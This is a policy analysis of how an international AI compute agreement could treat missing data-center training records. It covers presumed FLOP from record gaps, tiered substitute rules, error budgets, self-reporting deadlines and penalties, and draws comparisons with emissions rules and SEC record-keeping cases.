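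The assumed utilisation can determine whether a presumed total crosses a threshold. At 40%, the three-day gap comes to 1.025 × 10^25 FLOP. At 39% it falls just short of 10^25, and at the 50% the Commission assumes in its examples it reaches 1.28 × 10^25. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% even from developers estimating their own training runs, so a presumed total slightly above a threshold is weak evidence that anyone crossed it. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies for the EU, discusses the need for standard methods of estimation. An agreement should fix the utilisation figure before any gap occurs, because afterwards each side will know which figure helps it.

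The utilization figure must also match the way the agreement counts operations. The Commission leaves out calculations that training programs repeat to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass through a model adds about a third to training operations, so chips at 40% utilization by the Commission's count would be at about 53% if it included the repeated calculations.

The number of chips should come from the international registry, since the operator's own list may be among the missing records. If the gap in the records is longer for some groups of chips than for others, the inspectorate can apply the formula to each group and add the results.

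### The same gap on 2026 chips

The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips reach a threshold much sooner. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin chip at a peak of 4 petaFLOP (4,000 teraFLOP) per second in the 16-bit format, 17.5 in an 8-bit format and 35 in a 4-bit format meant for training. Formats with fewer bits store numbers less precisely but let the chip calculate faster. The table assumes 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation.

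| Chip and format | Peak per chip, petaFLOP per second | Presumed FLOP per missing day | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.989 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 70 hours |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.979 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 35 hours |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 17 hours |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 4 hours |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 hours |

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so training a given model takes roughly the same number of operations in 8 bits as in 16, but the chips finish sooner. The last two rows probably overstate what a real site could do, because memory and network connections have to keep up with the faster arithmetic. Even so, the choice of format changes the presumed figure almost ninefold for the same chip, far more than any plausible dispute over utilisation could change it.

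A hidden run need not use the same number format as the declared ones, so an operator's 16-bit records alone would not justify a request to use the 16-bit figure. A published speed for each type of chip, based on the fastest format in which developers are known to train large models, would be harder to exploit. The parties could revise these speeds every year.

### A tiered rule for computing records

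So far, the calculation has assumed that every chip was training throughout the gap. This is almost certainly wrong for a site that mostly serves customers and loses four hours of logs to a disk failure. The American emissions rules avoid this problem by using mild substitute values for short gaps at reliable plants, and an AI agreement could do the same. The tiers below are an illustration and do not come from an existing agreement or proposal.

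The missing value in this version is the site's training rate, the share of its peak capacity that goes into training. If a quarter of the chips are training at 40% utilisation, the rate is 10%. The rule looks at coverage over the past 12 months, the share of chip-hours with complete records that passed their checks, and updates it every hour during a gap:

- At 99.5% coverage or more, a gap of up to 6 hours takes the average training rate of the hours before and after. A longer gap takes the 90th percentile of the last 90 days, or the average if that is higher.
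- From 98% to just under 99.5%, the average applies only to gaps of up to 1 hour. Longer gaps take the higher of the average and the 95th percentile.
- From 95% to just under 98%, every gap takes the highest hourly rate of the last 90 days.
- Below 95%, the rule treats every chip as training at the agreed utilisation, here 40%.

Suppose the site with 100,000 H100s had a training rate of 10% just before and after a gap. Over the last 90 days, its hourly training rate had a 90th percentile of 16%, a 95th percentile of 24% and a maximum of 32%. The table shows the result if coverage stays within one tier throughout the gap.

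| Coverage | Rate for a 4-hour gap | Presumed FLOP | Rate for a 24-hour gap | Presumed FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% or more | 10% | 1.4 × 10^23 | 16% | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 98% to under 99.5% | 24% | 3.4 × 10^23 | 24% | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 95% to under 98% | 32% | 4.6 × 10^23 | 32% | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Under 95% | 40% | 5.7 × 10^23 | 40% | 3.4 × 10^24 |

If the inspectorate added the 24-hour gap to a declared run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would stay below 10^25 FLOP for a site in the top tier but exceed it for a site in any other tier. The hourly update matters for longer gaps because a site can change tier partway through. A site with a perfect record would drop out of the top tier in the 44th hour of a three-day gap, and the full three days would count as about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half the full-capacity figure.

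These coverage limits are much stricter than the 95%, 90% and 80% limits for power plants. At 95% coverage, the site could lose 438 hours of records a year, enough time for 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP at full capacity. At 99.5%, it could lose about 43 hours, enough for 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little for a whole training run of 10^25 FLOP.

That protection disappears with faster chips. In 43 hours, 100,000 Rubin chips training in the 8-bit format could perform about 10^26 operations. A small site has the opposite problem, because losing 2% of its records might leave room for only a trivial amount of training. It would therefore make sense to set the limits in FLOP. A gap could count as "short" if the chips could perform at most 1% of the threshold during it. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this would be 42 minutes at the site with 100,000 H100s and about 70 hours at one with 1,000.

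### Evidence that lowers the figure

An honest operator should be able to use any surviving evidence about a gap to lower the presumed amount of compute. In the lowest tier, the three-day gap counts as 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. If sealed meters on the servers show that 60,000 of the 100,000 chips were idle throughout, only the other 40,000 go into the formula, and the figure falls to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

An average power reading for the whole site is less useful. The H100's power limit is adjustable, up to 700 watts. Baker and colleagues explain that when a chip's clock speeds up, its operations rise in proportion but its power use rises nonlinearly. Chips slowed to half their rated power could therefore do more than half their usual work, and an inspectorate that halved the presumed figure could underestimate what they did.

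Power readings may also fit more than one explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could then choose one and show the results of the work it describes, but they point out that the operator could use this choice to hide work. Suppose one server could have done either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. In fact it swapped the jobs and did 200 units of each, so half of its work stays hidden. The remedy is to reject an explanation if a better assignment of the jobs would have produced more of both.

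Matching checkpoints show what the chips were training. Suppose the operator has checkpoints of a declared 500-billion-parameter model from both sides of the three-day gap, and the data shows that the model trained on 2 trillion tokens between them. The Commission's approximation for large language models is 6 operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This leaves about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP of the presumed figure unexplained. The explained 6 × 10^24 FLOP still counts as part of the known run. If that run has a size limit, the operator's own evidence might show that the run exceeded it.

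To verify the training between two checkpoints three days apart, inspectors would need nearly six months to rerun it all on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the operator also kept hourly checkpoints from within the gap, inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen hours instead. Otherwise they would have to rely on weaker tests, such as checking whether the later model shows signs of having memorised the declared data.

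The agreement should list the acceptable evidence in advance and require operators to collect it continuously, as with scrubber data at power plants, because an operator will otherwise volunteer meter readings only when they help its case. If the required readings for the same hours are missing too, the presumed figure should not change.

### Where data centers differ from chimneys

A power plant's recent emissions are a reasonable guide to an hour without a reading, because the plant burns similar fuel from one hour to the next. Data center chips, however, can switch from serving customers to training within minutes. An operator planning a hidden run could also keep its recorded history looking harmless, and the 90th percentile of that history would then reflect only its declared work.

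Under the emissions rules in the eCFR, a plant that burns several fuels may keep a separate history for each and fill a gap from the history of the fuel it was burning at the time. An AI operator might likewise want separate histories for training and for serving customers. But the missing record is often the one that would show which of these the chips were doing, so the operator would need other evidence to use the history that gives the lower presumed amount of compute.

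An overestimate also has different effects under emissions trading and under a limit on training runs. If a substitute value overstates a plant's emissions by 10%, its owner buys 10% more allowances. A developer has no market in which to buy allowances for extra compute, and a 10% overestimate could put a permitted run above the limit. Rule-makers would have to decide separately whether a presumed excess counts as a violation.

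The EU AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer can contest the resulting classification by showing that the model's capabilities present no systemic risk. This defence would not help an operator accused of a run that the inspectorate inferred from a gap in its records, because if the run never took place, there is no model to test.

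Some proposed limits would make the formula much harsher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, forbids further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP and puts runs above 10^22 FLOP under monitoring. The site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10^22 in about 4 minutes. The draft's rules for chip clusters apply above 16 H100s, and a cluster of that size would need about six months to reach 10^23 FLOP. With limits this low, a full-capacity presumption would make nearly every network fault at a large site look like a forbidden run. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that agreements can limit processing speed instead of total compute. The formula would then depend only on the number and type of chips without records, not on the length of the gap.

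What to count is also less clear for compute. A ton of sulfur dioxide is the same whichever boiler produced it, but it can be unclear whether a computing operation belongs to training. The Commission counts the compute used to generate training data that is not public, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count model evaluations, failed experiments, or the training of a separate model that scores another model's answers.

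Reinforcement learning makes the boundary harder to observe. The model typically produces many answers, a scoring method rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and its power readings may look like those from serving customers. It would still seem to count under the Commission's general rule, because it contributes to the model's capabilities. Proof that the chips were running inference during a gap should therefore not be enough to reduce the presumed figure to zero. The operator would also have to show that the answers went to customers, perhaps with the hashes from a network tap or the customers' own copies.

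### Adding gaps together or assigning them to a run

The Acid Rain Program adds up a plant's emissions over the year, but a limit on individual training runs does not determine which gaps to count together. Suppose an operator with three H100 sites has the following gaps in one year, all valued at full capacity and 40% utilisation.

| Month and site | Chips | Length of gap | Presumed FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
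| February, site A | 100,000 | 12 hours | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| May, site B | 40,000 | 2 days | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| September, site C | 20,000 | 10 days | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Total | | | 1.13 × 10^25 |

No single gap reaches 10^25 FLOP, but their sum does. Adding them means assuming that the operator trained one hidden model in stages, copying it from site to site between gaps, which is technically possible. The gaps could also coincide. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together on one large run. Twenty sites of that size, each missing the same three days of records, could together have performed 10^25 FLOP, although each alone would account for only 5 × 10^23.

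The alternative is to assign the gaps to the operator's largest declared run, on the suspicion that the operator understated that run's size. Suppose site B trained a declared model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP between April and June. Assigning all three gaps to this run brings its total to 1.63 × 10^25 FLOP. If only gaps during the run count, adding the May gap brings the total to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But the operator chose the dates it declared, so limiting the assignment to those dates lets it influence the result.

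*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* describes another way to understate a run's compute. A developer could present results from an earlier job as ordinary outside data, leaving the earlier operations out of the count. The paper proposes adding the hash and size of all incoming data to the log that counts operations. An inspectorate could use these entries to investigate whether a declared run began with a model that the operator had trained during a gap in records elsewhere.

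Which method is stricter depends on the rule. If the agreement caps every run at 10^25 FLOP, assigning all the gaps to a declared run always gives at least as high a total as counting them as a separate run. If the agreement requires approval for large runs, assigning the gaps to a declared run can favour the operator. For example, if the parties had approved the run at site B for up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, all three gaps could be added to it without exceeding its limit, whereas counting them separately would give an unapproved run of more than 10^25 FLOP.

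Simply adding up the gaps is also unfair to large operators. An operator with a million H100s and 99.9% coverage would be missing an average of almost nine hours of records per chip each year. At full capacity this is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the gaps come from thousands of unrelated server failures. The inspectorate could leave out gaps that a large run could hardly have used. For example, moving a 14-terabyte checkpoint over one 100-gigabit link takes about 19 minutes, so a run that moved between sites would gain little from gaps of that length. But a large site has many links, and a run that stayed at one site would not have to move its checkpoint so far. The exclusion would therefore have to be narrow, perhaps covering only brief failures of single servers at unrelated times.

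The inspectorate could therefore run both tests, adding up the usable gaps over a rolling 12 months (the assumed length of the longest run) and separately adding to each declared run the gaps that might belong to it. Both tests should assume full capacity during the gaps, minus any use the surviving evidence explains, because the lower values for short gaps would let an operator split a large run across many of them. A gap could raise a question under both tests, but the final accounts should count it only once, since the same chips could not have worked at full capacity on two runs during the same hours.

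Companies could also divide a run among themselves, which is a reason to add up gaps across a whole country, but that would require much better records. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A state with 5 million chips of the H100's speed would need record coverage above 99.98% to keep a year's gaps below 10^25 FLOP. It would be more practical to add gaps across companies only when the gaps coincide in time or occur at sites with a shared owner, a shared customer or unusually large data transfers between them.

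## Accidental loss, error budgets and self-reporting

A state with several million chips can keep the compute missing from a year's records below a training threshold only if its operators lose almost no records. It is hard to say whether honest operators could do that, because companies publish much more about how often their chips fail than about how often they lose logs.

### How often chips fail

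At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 training, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 95 interruptions a day.

Newer figures vary widely. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. They estimate one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips. The table converts these figures to the same units, assuming eight chips per server for the 32,000-chip job.

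| Cluster | Chip-hours per interruption | Interruptions a day on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 50,700 | 95 |
| Meta, later job, about 32,000 chips | 83,500 | 58 |
| Meta, estimate for 100,000 chips | 30,000 | 160 |
| B200 cluster, 504 chips | 39,100 | 123 |

Meta's two newer figures are not proportional to the number of chips. At the rate of the 32,000-chip job, 100,000 chips would have about 29 interruptions a day, but one failure every 18 minutes is 80 a day. An inspectorate therefore can't predict a large site's failure rate by multiplying up a small site's.

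### From a failed chip to a missing log

Most of these failures stop a job without destroying its records. When a chip's memory fails, the server's processor, disk and network connection usually still work, and the chip's driver writes a fault code to the system log. The B200 cluster's staff detect failures mainly from these codes, so a failure often adds to the records.

Other failures do threaten records. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, 109 (16%) involved solid-state drives, a server's main memory, the core of its operating system or a system restart. A firmware bug switched some drives to read-only mode, in which a server can keep old log entries but not write new ones.

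The loss depends on how often each server copies its records elsewhere. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips has 80 failures a day, and each one wipes everything on an eight-chip server. If the servers copy their logs to a central store once a day, each failure destroys 12 hours of records on average, and the site loses 7,680 chip-hours a day, or 0.32% of the total. If the servers copy them every 20 seconds, the site loses less than two chip-hours a day, under 0.0001%. Meta's diagnostic tool already collects data from all chips every 5 to 20 seconds, although the servers hold that data only temporarily.

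Hardware faults can also spoil a record without deleting it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from ByteDance, which in three months detected 38,236 failures with an explicit fault signal and 5,948 without one. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that had produced invalid numbers or silently corrupted data, and some investigations took days. If inspectors reran training that had used such a server, their result might differ from the operator's checkpoint even if the operator had recorded everything faithfully. The operator would need to keep the server so that inspectors could test it.

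Normally, one failed chip stops the whole training job. Meta's solution to frequent failures, described by Salpekar and colleagues, is to divide the chips into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so the healthy groups can continue while a failed one recovers. On about 98,000 chips, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. But the amount of data in each training step varies with the number of working groups, so inspectors who want to rerun a step also need a record of which groups took part.

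### Log losses at cloud providers

The largest documented losses come from software and configuration mistakes, which can affect thousands of servers at once. In November 2025, OpenAI split a service into several smaller ones and did not correctly set a variable that one of them needed to publish audit logs. These logs show business customers who has created or deleted access keys, projects and users in their accounts. A second fault disrupted OpenAI's monitoring, and the company had no alert for a drop in log entries. It learned of the loss when customers reported it on 19 February 2026, and fixed the setting within hours, according to OpenAI (2026).

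OpenAI then rebuilt some of the missing entries from other data. The rebuilt entries do not show who made each change or from which internet address, and for several types of event OpenAI could recover only the latest change. A data center that lost its job records and rebuilt them this way might be able to prove that a job ran but not who ran it.

Cloudflare lost about 55% of the logs it should have sent to customers during a 3.5-hour period in November 2024 (Cloudflare, 2024). A faulty update produced a blank list of the customers who wanted logs. This triggered a safety feature, meant to prevent losses, that forwarded logs for every customer. Staff reversed the update in under five minutes, but the extra logs had already overwhelmed the storage buffers, whose overload protection nobody had configured.

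Two months earlier, Microsoft had lost some cloud security logs from a period of several weeks after a fix for one bug triggered another. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* (2024) explains that Microsoft detected the fault after three days but took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround.

Cloud.gov, a US government hosting service, had a much smaller loss. Pingoru's *Cloud.gov incident* (2025) reports that after a change in log processing, about 0.0042% of entries failed to enter the logging system over 26 days. It also reports that a new encryption requirement kept some other logs out of the system for 13 days the following month. Sometimes records are inaccessible but not lost. One night in April 2026, customers of the AI cloud company Nebius could not read their logs and audit trails, but the system was still writing them with a delay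 (Nebius' *Degraded logs, metrics and audit trails availability* (2026)).

These cases don't give a general rate of loss, because companies are more likely to announce the losses their customers notice, and the logs mostly concern customer accounts and web traffic, not training. But they suggest that an honest operator could keep nearly perfect records for years and then lose days or months of one type of record through a single bad setting. An agreement designed only for small, scattered losses would work badly in that case.

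### Setting the error budget in FLOP

An error budget is the amount of accidental record loss that an agreement allows before harsher consequences apply. Even a small percentage can cover a large amount of compute. For a site with 100,000 H100s, a budget of 0.5% a year allows the loss of records for 4.38 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, as in the top coverage tier. That is enough compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens.

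The operator could use up the same budget by keeping no records for any of its chips for 44 hours, or by never keeping records for 500 of them. If the agreement renewed the budget every 1 January, the operator could use one year's allowance in the last 44 hours of December and the next year's in the first 44 hours of January. In under four days it could perform 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP without records and stay within both budgets. Counting losses over a rolling 12 months would prevent this.

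A budget in FLOP adjusts to the size of the site:

permitted missing share = budget ÷ (chips × 8,760 × operations per chip-hour)

For a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the parties might set the budget at a tenth of that, 10^24 FLOP a year. The table again assumes 40% utilisation.

| Site | Permitted missing share | Time with all records missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 8% | 29 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 0.8% | 70 hours |
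| 100,000 H100s | 0.08% | 7 hours |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 0.008% | 42 minutes |
| 100,000 Rubin chips, 8-bit format | 0.0045% | 24 minutes |

An operator that is allowed to lose 8% of its records has little reason to look after them, so small sites also need a percentage limit. A 0.5% limit would be stricter than the FLOP budget for sites below about 16,000 H100s, and the FLOP budget would be stricter for larger sites. The FLOP budget should also apply to the operator as a whole rather than to each site. Otherwise a company with ten sites could lose records covering 10^25 FLOP without exceeding the budget at any of them.

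The documented losses indicate how strict these limits are. Cloudflare's incident was equivalent to losing every log for about 1.9 hours. A comparable loss would use about a quarter of the annual budget at the site with 100,000 H100s and nearly three times the budget at the site with a million. Thirteen days without records would exceed the budget at every site in the table except the smallest.

The parties could start with a trial year in which operators report losses without penalty. If honest operators turned out to lose more records than the budget allows, requiring better backups would be safer than raising the budget, because a larger budget would leave more room for a hidden training run.

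### Length, clustering and timing

A yearly total doesn't distinguish many short gaps from one long one. The agreement could therefore let an operator count only short gaps against its budget, again meaning those equivalent to at most 1% of the threshold. At the site with 100,000 H100s, the budget covers about ten site-wide gaps at the 42-minute limit. Any longer gap would lead to an inquiry, even if the operator had used none of its budget.

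The length limit would also make it less efficient to split a hidden run across several gaps. According to Salpekar and colleagues, restarting an ordinary training job on about 100,000 chips takes up to ten minutes. An operator who had to restart within each 42-minute gap would lose up to a quarter of it.

Unrelated failures also tend to be scattered. If a site loses 0.08% of its records through independent failures of eight-chip servers, about ten of its 12,500 servers will be without records at any given moment. The probability that 30 or more will be without records at once by chance is less than one in a million. A cluster can have an innocent shared cause, such as a broken switch or a faulty update, but the operator should then be able to name it and show the repair.

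A separate limit for each chip would expose the 500 chips that never have records. For instance, inspectors could examine any chip with more than 1% of its hours missing. Some would turn out to be faulty, like Meta's seven troublesome servers, and the operator could withdraw them from service. A violator might rotate the hidden work among different chips to stay below the limit, but it would have to move the model each time, and taps on the internal network could detect the transfers.

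To test whether gaps occur at random times, the inspectorate could use the method Mu and colleagues applied to air pollution monitors. It would count the gaps that fall within a few days of an inspection notice or overlap with unusually high power use, then compare that count with the count for random dates. Maintenance could also produce a pattern, so operators should file their maintenance schedules in advance.

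### What a self-report should contain

Soon after a loss, the operator knows details that inspectors would struggle to find a year later, such as which update it had just installed or which disk it was about to throw away. Existing rules are meant to capture such information quickly. Under SEC Rule 17a-11, a broker-dealer that fails to keep its required books current must give notice the same day and specify which books are affected. Within 48 hours of the notice, it must report what it is doing to correct the problem (FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-11 and Related Interpretations*).

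EU data protection law gives companies longer, requiring them to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours, and the European Parliament was still considering the change in July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make little difference, because companies will still need more time to gather details and will follow a brief first notice with a fuller report.

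An AI agreement could adopt this staged approach. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after the records stop | Chips, times and types of record affected; last intact entry; list of what the operator has preserved |
| 72 hours | Likely cause, temporary repair, first estimate of the presumed FLOP |
| 21 days | Confirmed cause, permanent repair, recovered records and other evidence |
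| 60 days | Result of the inspectorate's own test of the repair |

The reporting deadlines in the table run from when the records stop. If they ran from when the operator became aware of the loss, an operator could delay reporting by not checking its records. Under the European rule's wording, OpenAI would have had until 22 February 2026 to report a loss that began in November. Heartbeats and hourly roots would reveal many gaps immediately, and an automatic alert could detect a sudden fall in the number of entries. OpenAI added such alerts for each type of event after its loss.

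Staff could not write a separate report for each of 80 failures a day, but software could list the short, single-server gaps in a daily summary. Exempting harmless gaps from reporting, as EU law does for low-risk data breaches, would let the operator decide which of its own gaps were harmless.

Preserving remnants means keeping the failed drives, error messages and old settings, and suspending deletion of any data that could help to rebuild the record. OpenAI asked its cloud provider for detailed database histories, but these were unavailable. In one incident described by Pingoru, Cloud.gov's engineers could still reach the entries that its logging system could not process, because these had gone to separate offline storage. Operators should add rebuilt entries as new entries, labelled as rebuilt, so that inspectors do not mistake them for originals.

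First reports will often be wrong. Cloud.gov initially described its 26-day fault as lasting a few hours. In another case, it announced that it had failed to collect database logs for about five weeks, then discovered that the logs were all there and its search had been faulty (Pingoru). An agreement should therefore allow prompt corrections without penalty, but require the first version to stay in the append-only log so that inspectors can see what changed.

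To check the repair, inspectors could request records from randomly chosen chips and hours, and require the operator to repeat the fault on purpose. Salpekar and colleagues tested Meta's diagnostic tool by causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. A similar drill could test whether logs survive when a server, a switch or the log store fails. Cloudflare had not regularly tested whether its system could handle the volume of logs that its own safety feature would cause.

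### Credit for reporting

The EPA's Audit Policy reduces civil penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own environmental violations. These penalties have two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one that recovers what the company gained from it. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions does not pay the gravity part, but EPA can still collect the gain. If the company meets every condition except having found the violation through a systematic check, the gravity part falls by 75% (EPA). The revised policy gives companies 21 days to disclose a violation (EPA (2000)).

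Suppose a violation carries a gravity penalty of $3 million and saved the company $1 million. If the company stays silent and is caught, it owes $4 million. If it reports and meets all nine conditions, it owes at most $1 million, so reporting is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is above 25%. With the 75% reduction, it owes up to $1.75 million, and the chance of discovery has to be above 44%. Leniency therefore encourages reporting only if companies expect inspectors to find a good share of what they hide.

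An AI agreement could make the same division. A prompt report would reduce the penalty for failing to keep records, but the presumed FLOP would stay in the accounts until other evidence explained the missing hours. If reporting also erased the presumed FLOP, a violator could carry out a hidden run, delete the logs and report an accident.

The EPA's policy also excludes violations that a company discovers through legally required monitoring, as National Law Review explains. An AI agreement could not copy this condition directly, because the agreement would require operators to monitor nearly all their records. But it could give the most credit for reporting losses that inspectors would probably have missed. Inspectors would see a heartbeat failure even if the operator did not report it, whereas they might not notice a lost training transcript unless someone requested it.

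Regulators cannot easily measure whether leniency increases reporting, because they do not know how many violations companies leave unreported. An AI inspectorate could use random checks to better estimate the share of losses an operator reports. If the checks found 30 missing records and the operator had already reported 24 of them, the operator would appear to report about 80% of its losses. The inspectorate could compare this share before and after a rule change, or between operators under different rules, to see whether leniency increases reporting.

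### Records destroyed by outsiders

A strict presumption also gives a rival state a reason to destroy an operator's records. The rival could hack the log store or bribe an administrator, then demand an inspection. But if the agreement excused every loss caused by an outside attack, operators could stage attacks on themselves.

An American court considered a related problem in *MasterObjects v. Amazon* (2022). Hackers had locked MasterObjects' files, and everything from before 2016 remained inaccessible despite hundreds of hours of recovery work. Amazon argued that nobody could know what the missing documents contained. The court-appointed special master rejected this argument because the rule required proof that the loss had harmed Amazon's case. He also found no evidence that MasterObjects had failed to take reasonable steps to protect its data, and doubted that the files were "lost", since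 a decryption key might still turn up (National Law Review).

The reasonable-steps test would be a fair way to decide whether a hacked operator has breached its duty to keep records. It does not help with the compute accounts, because an inspectorate can rarely prove what a missing log contained. If the presumed FLOP stays in the accounts, a rival that carried out the hack may incriminate the operator, and if it is removed, a violator may hide a training run.

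A surviving copy avoids this choice if it is far enough away. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). Each Amazon cloud region has several separate sites that can back each other up, but the strikes disabled two of the three in the Emirates at once, so standard recovery plans failed (TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). 404 Media reported that Amazon advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026)).

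The benefit of a second copy depends on how often both copies fail together. If each copy loses 0.5% of its records and the losses are independent, 0.0025% of records are lost from both. If one loss in ten affects both copies, the figure is 0.05%, twenty times as high. The second copy should therefore be in another region, have different administrators and passwords, and refuse all deletions until the retention period ends, so that one stolen password or mistaken command doesn't erase both.

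A site that writes 1,000 ordinary log entries a second, at 200 bytes each, produces about 17 gigabytes a day, which is little enough to encrypt and send abroad as the entries are written. Checkpoints take longer to copy and can be lost before the copy is complete.

If an attacker does destroy every copy, the inspectorate could suspend the presumed FLOP while it investigates the attack and the missing hours. The operator would have to hand over its security logs and keep any locked files in case a key appears. Witnessed roots would prevent the attacker from replacing older entries with incriminating ones. The utility's meter readings and the customers' own copies would be held outside the log store, so they could still help explain the missing hours unless the attacker reached them too.

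## What missing records cost in finance, tax and trade cases

An agreement needs to set a consequence for cases where every copy of a record is gone. National legal systems have long faced the same problem and have at least four ways of dealing with it. Financial regulators fine a firm for the missing record, whatever it contained. Tax offices estimate the missing figure. Trade authorities choose among the facts they have, and may choose those that hurt an exporter that did not cooperate. A new European law requires courts to presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence.

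### Fines for missing messages

American broker-dealers must keep the messages their employees send about the firm's business. By 2021 many employees were sending these messages by text or WhatsApp from their own phones, and most firms kept no copies. That December, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, began bringing cases over these "off-channel" messages.

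In September 2022, the SEC charged 16 firms with failing to keep employees' business messages, and the firms agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in total (SEC, 2022). The firms collected messages from the phones of a sample of employees, and investigators used these to establish that records were missing. The firms admitted that staff at several levels, including senior executives, had routinely discussed business in such messages for more than three years.

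The SEC had to show only that the rule covered the messages and that the firms had not kept them, not that the messages concealed fraud. It added that the failures had probably deprived it of evidence in other investigations, but it did not try to determine what that evidence would have proved.

The SEC (2026) later counted 95 such actions from fiscal year 2022 onwards, with $2.3 billion in penalties. The CFTC (2024) had collected another $1.202 billion from 24 institutions by August 2024. Individual fines varied widely, but Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the combined total at nearly $3.6 billion.

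| Date | Regulator | Firms | Fine for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | SEC | Eight large banks, with affiliates | $125 million |
| September 2022 | SEC | Jefferies and Nomura | $50 million |
| September 2022 | SEC | Cantor Fitzgerald | $10 million |
| August 2024 | SEC | BNY | $40 million |
| January 2025 | SEC | Twelve firms | $600,000 to $12 million |
| September 2025 | CFTC | BNY, Santander and SMBC | $500,000 |
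| January 2026 | FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator | Benjamin F. Edwards | $750,000 |

Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* lists the six factors that SEC staff considered: self-reporting, cooperation, the size of the firm, the number of people and messages involved, the firm's efforts to comply, and earlier cases. None of them concerns what the missing messages contained. Self-reporting counted most. BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* reports that the firm that paid only $600,000 had reported itself.

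Nearly all the firms settled, so courts had little chance to test the charge until *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, described in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026). The SEC accused several of Arete's former representatives of fraud in selling shares in an oil and gas venture, and the firm of failing to keep their text messages. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the theory that two representatives had committed fraud by hiding their conduct in off-channel messages. But he let the record-keeping charge against the firm go ahead, along with the charge that the same two had helped it break the rule. Arete objected that the whole industry had the same problem, and the judge replied that misconduct does not become excusable because it recurs. The ruling was preliminary, so the SEC still had to prove its case.

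In 2024 two SEC commissioners accepted a practical objection and dissented from a settlement because they saw no way for firms to comply, however hard they tried. Nobody can capture every message on every employee's phone. A duty to keep logs that machines write would be easier to meet, provided the agreement lists the logs. Arete also argued that the SEC's requirement that it keep messages relating to its "business as such" was too vague to enforce. A data center operator could say the same of a duty to keep "relevant training records".

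### How the same breach became cheaper

The rule on messages has not changed since 2021, but the penalties have. After the change of administration in January 2025, the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, called the earlier cases "exactly how regulators should not act", according to The Bond Buyer's *SEC's Atkins criticizes off-channel comms enforcement*. In April 2026 the SEC described them as a misuse of its resources because they had identified no direct harm to investors. The CFTC had once collected $75 million to $100 million from each of several large banks, but in September 2025 it settled for $500,000 a bank, Banking Dive reported.

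The duty itself may also become lighter. In November 2026 the SEC told the White House that it could soon propose reducing investment advisers' record-keeping burden, according to *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026). The SEC's rulemaking agenda also includes possible changes for broker-dealers (Law360, *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*).

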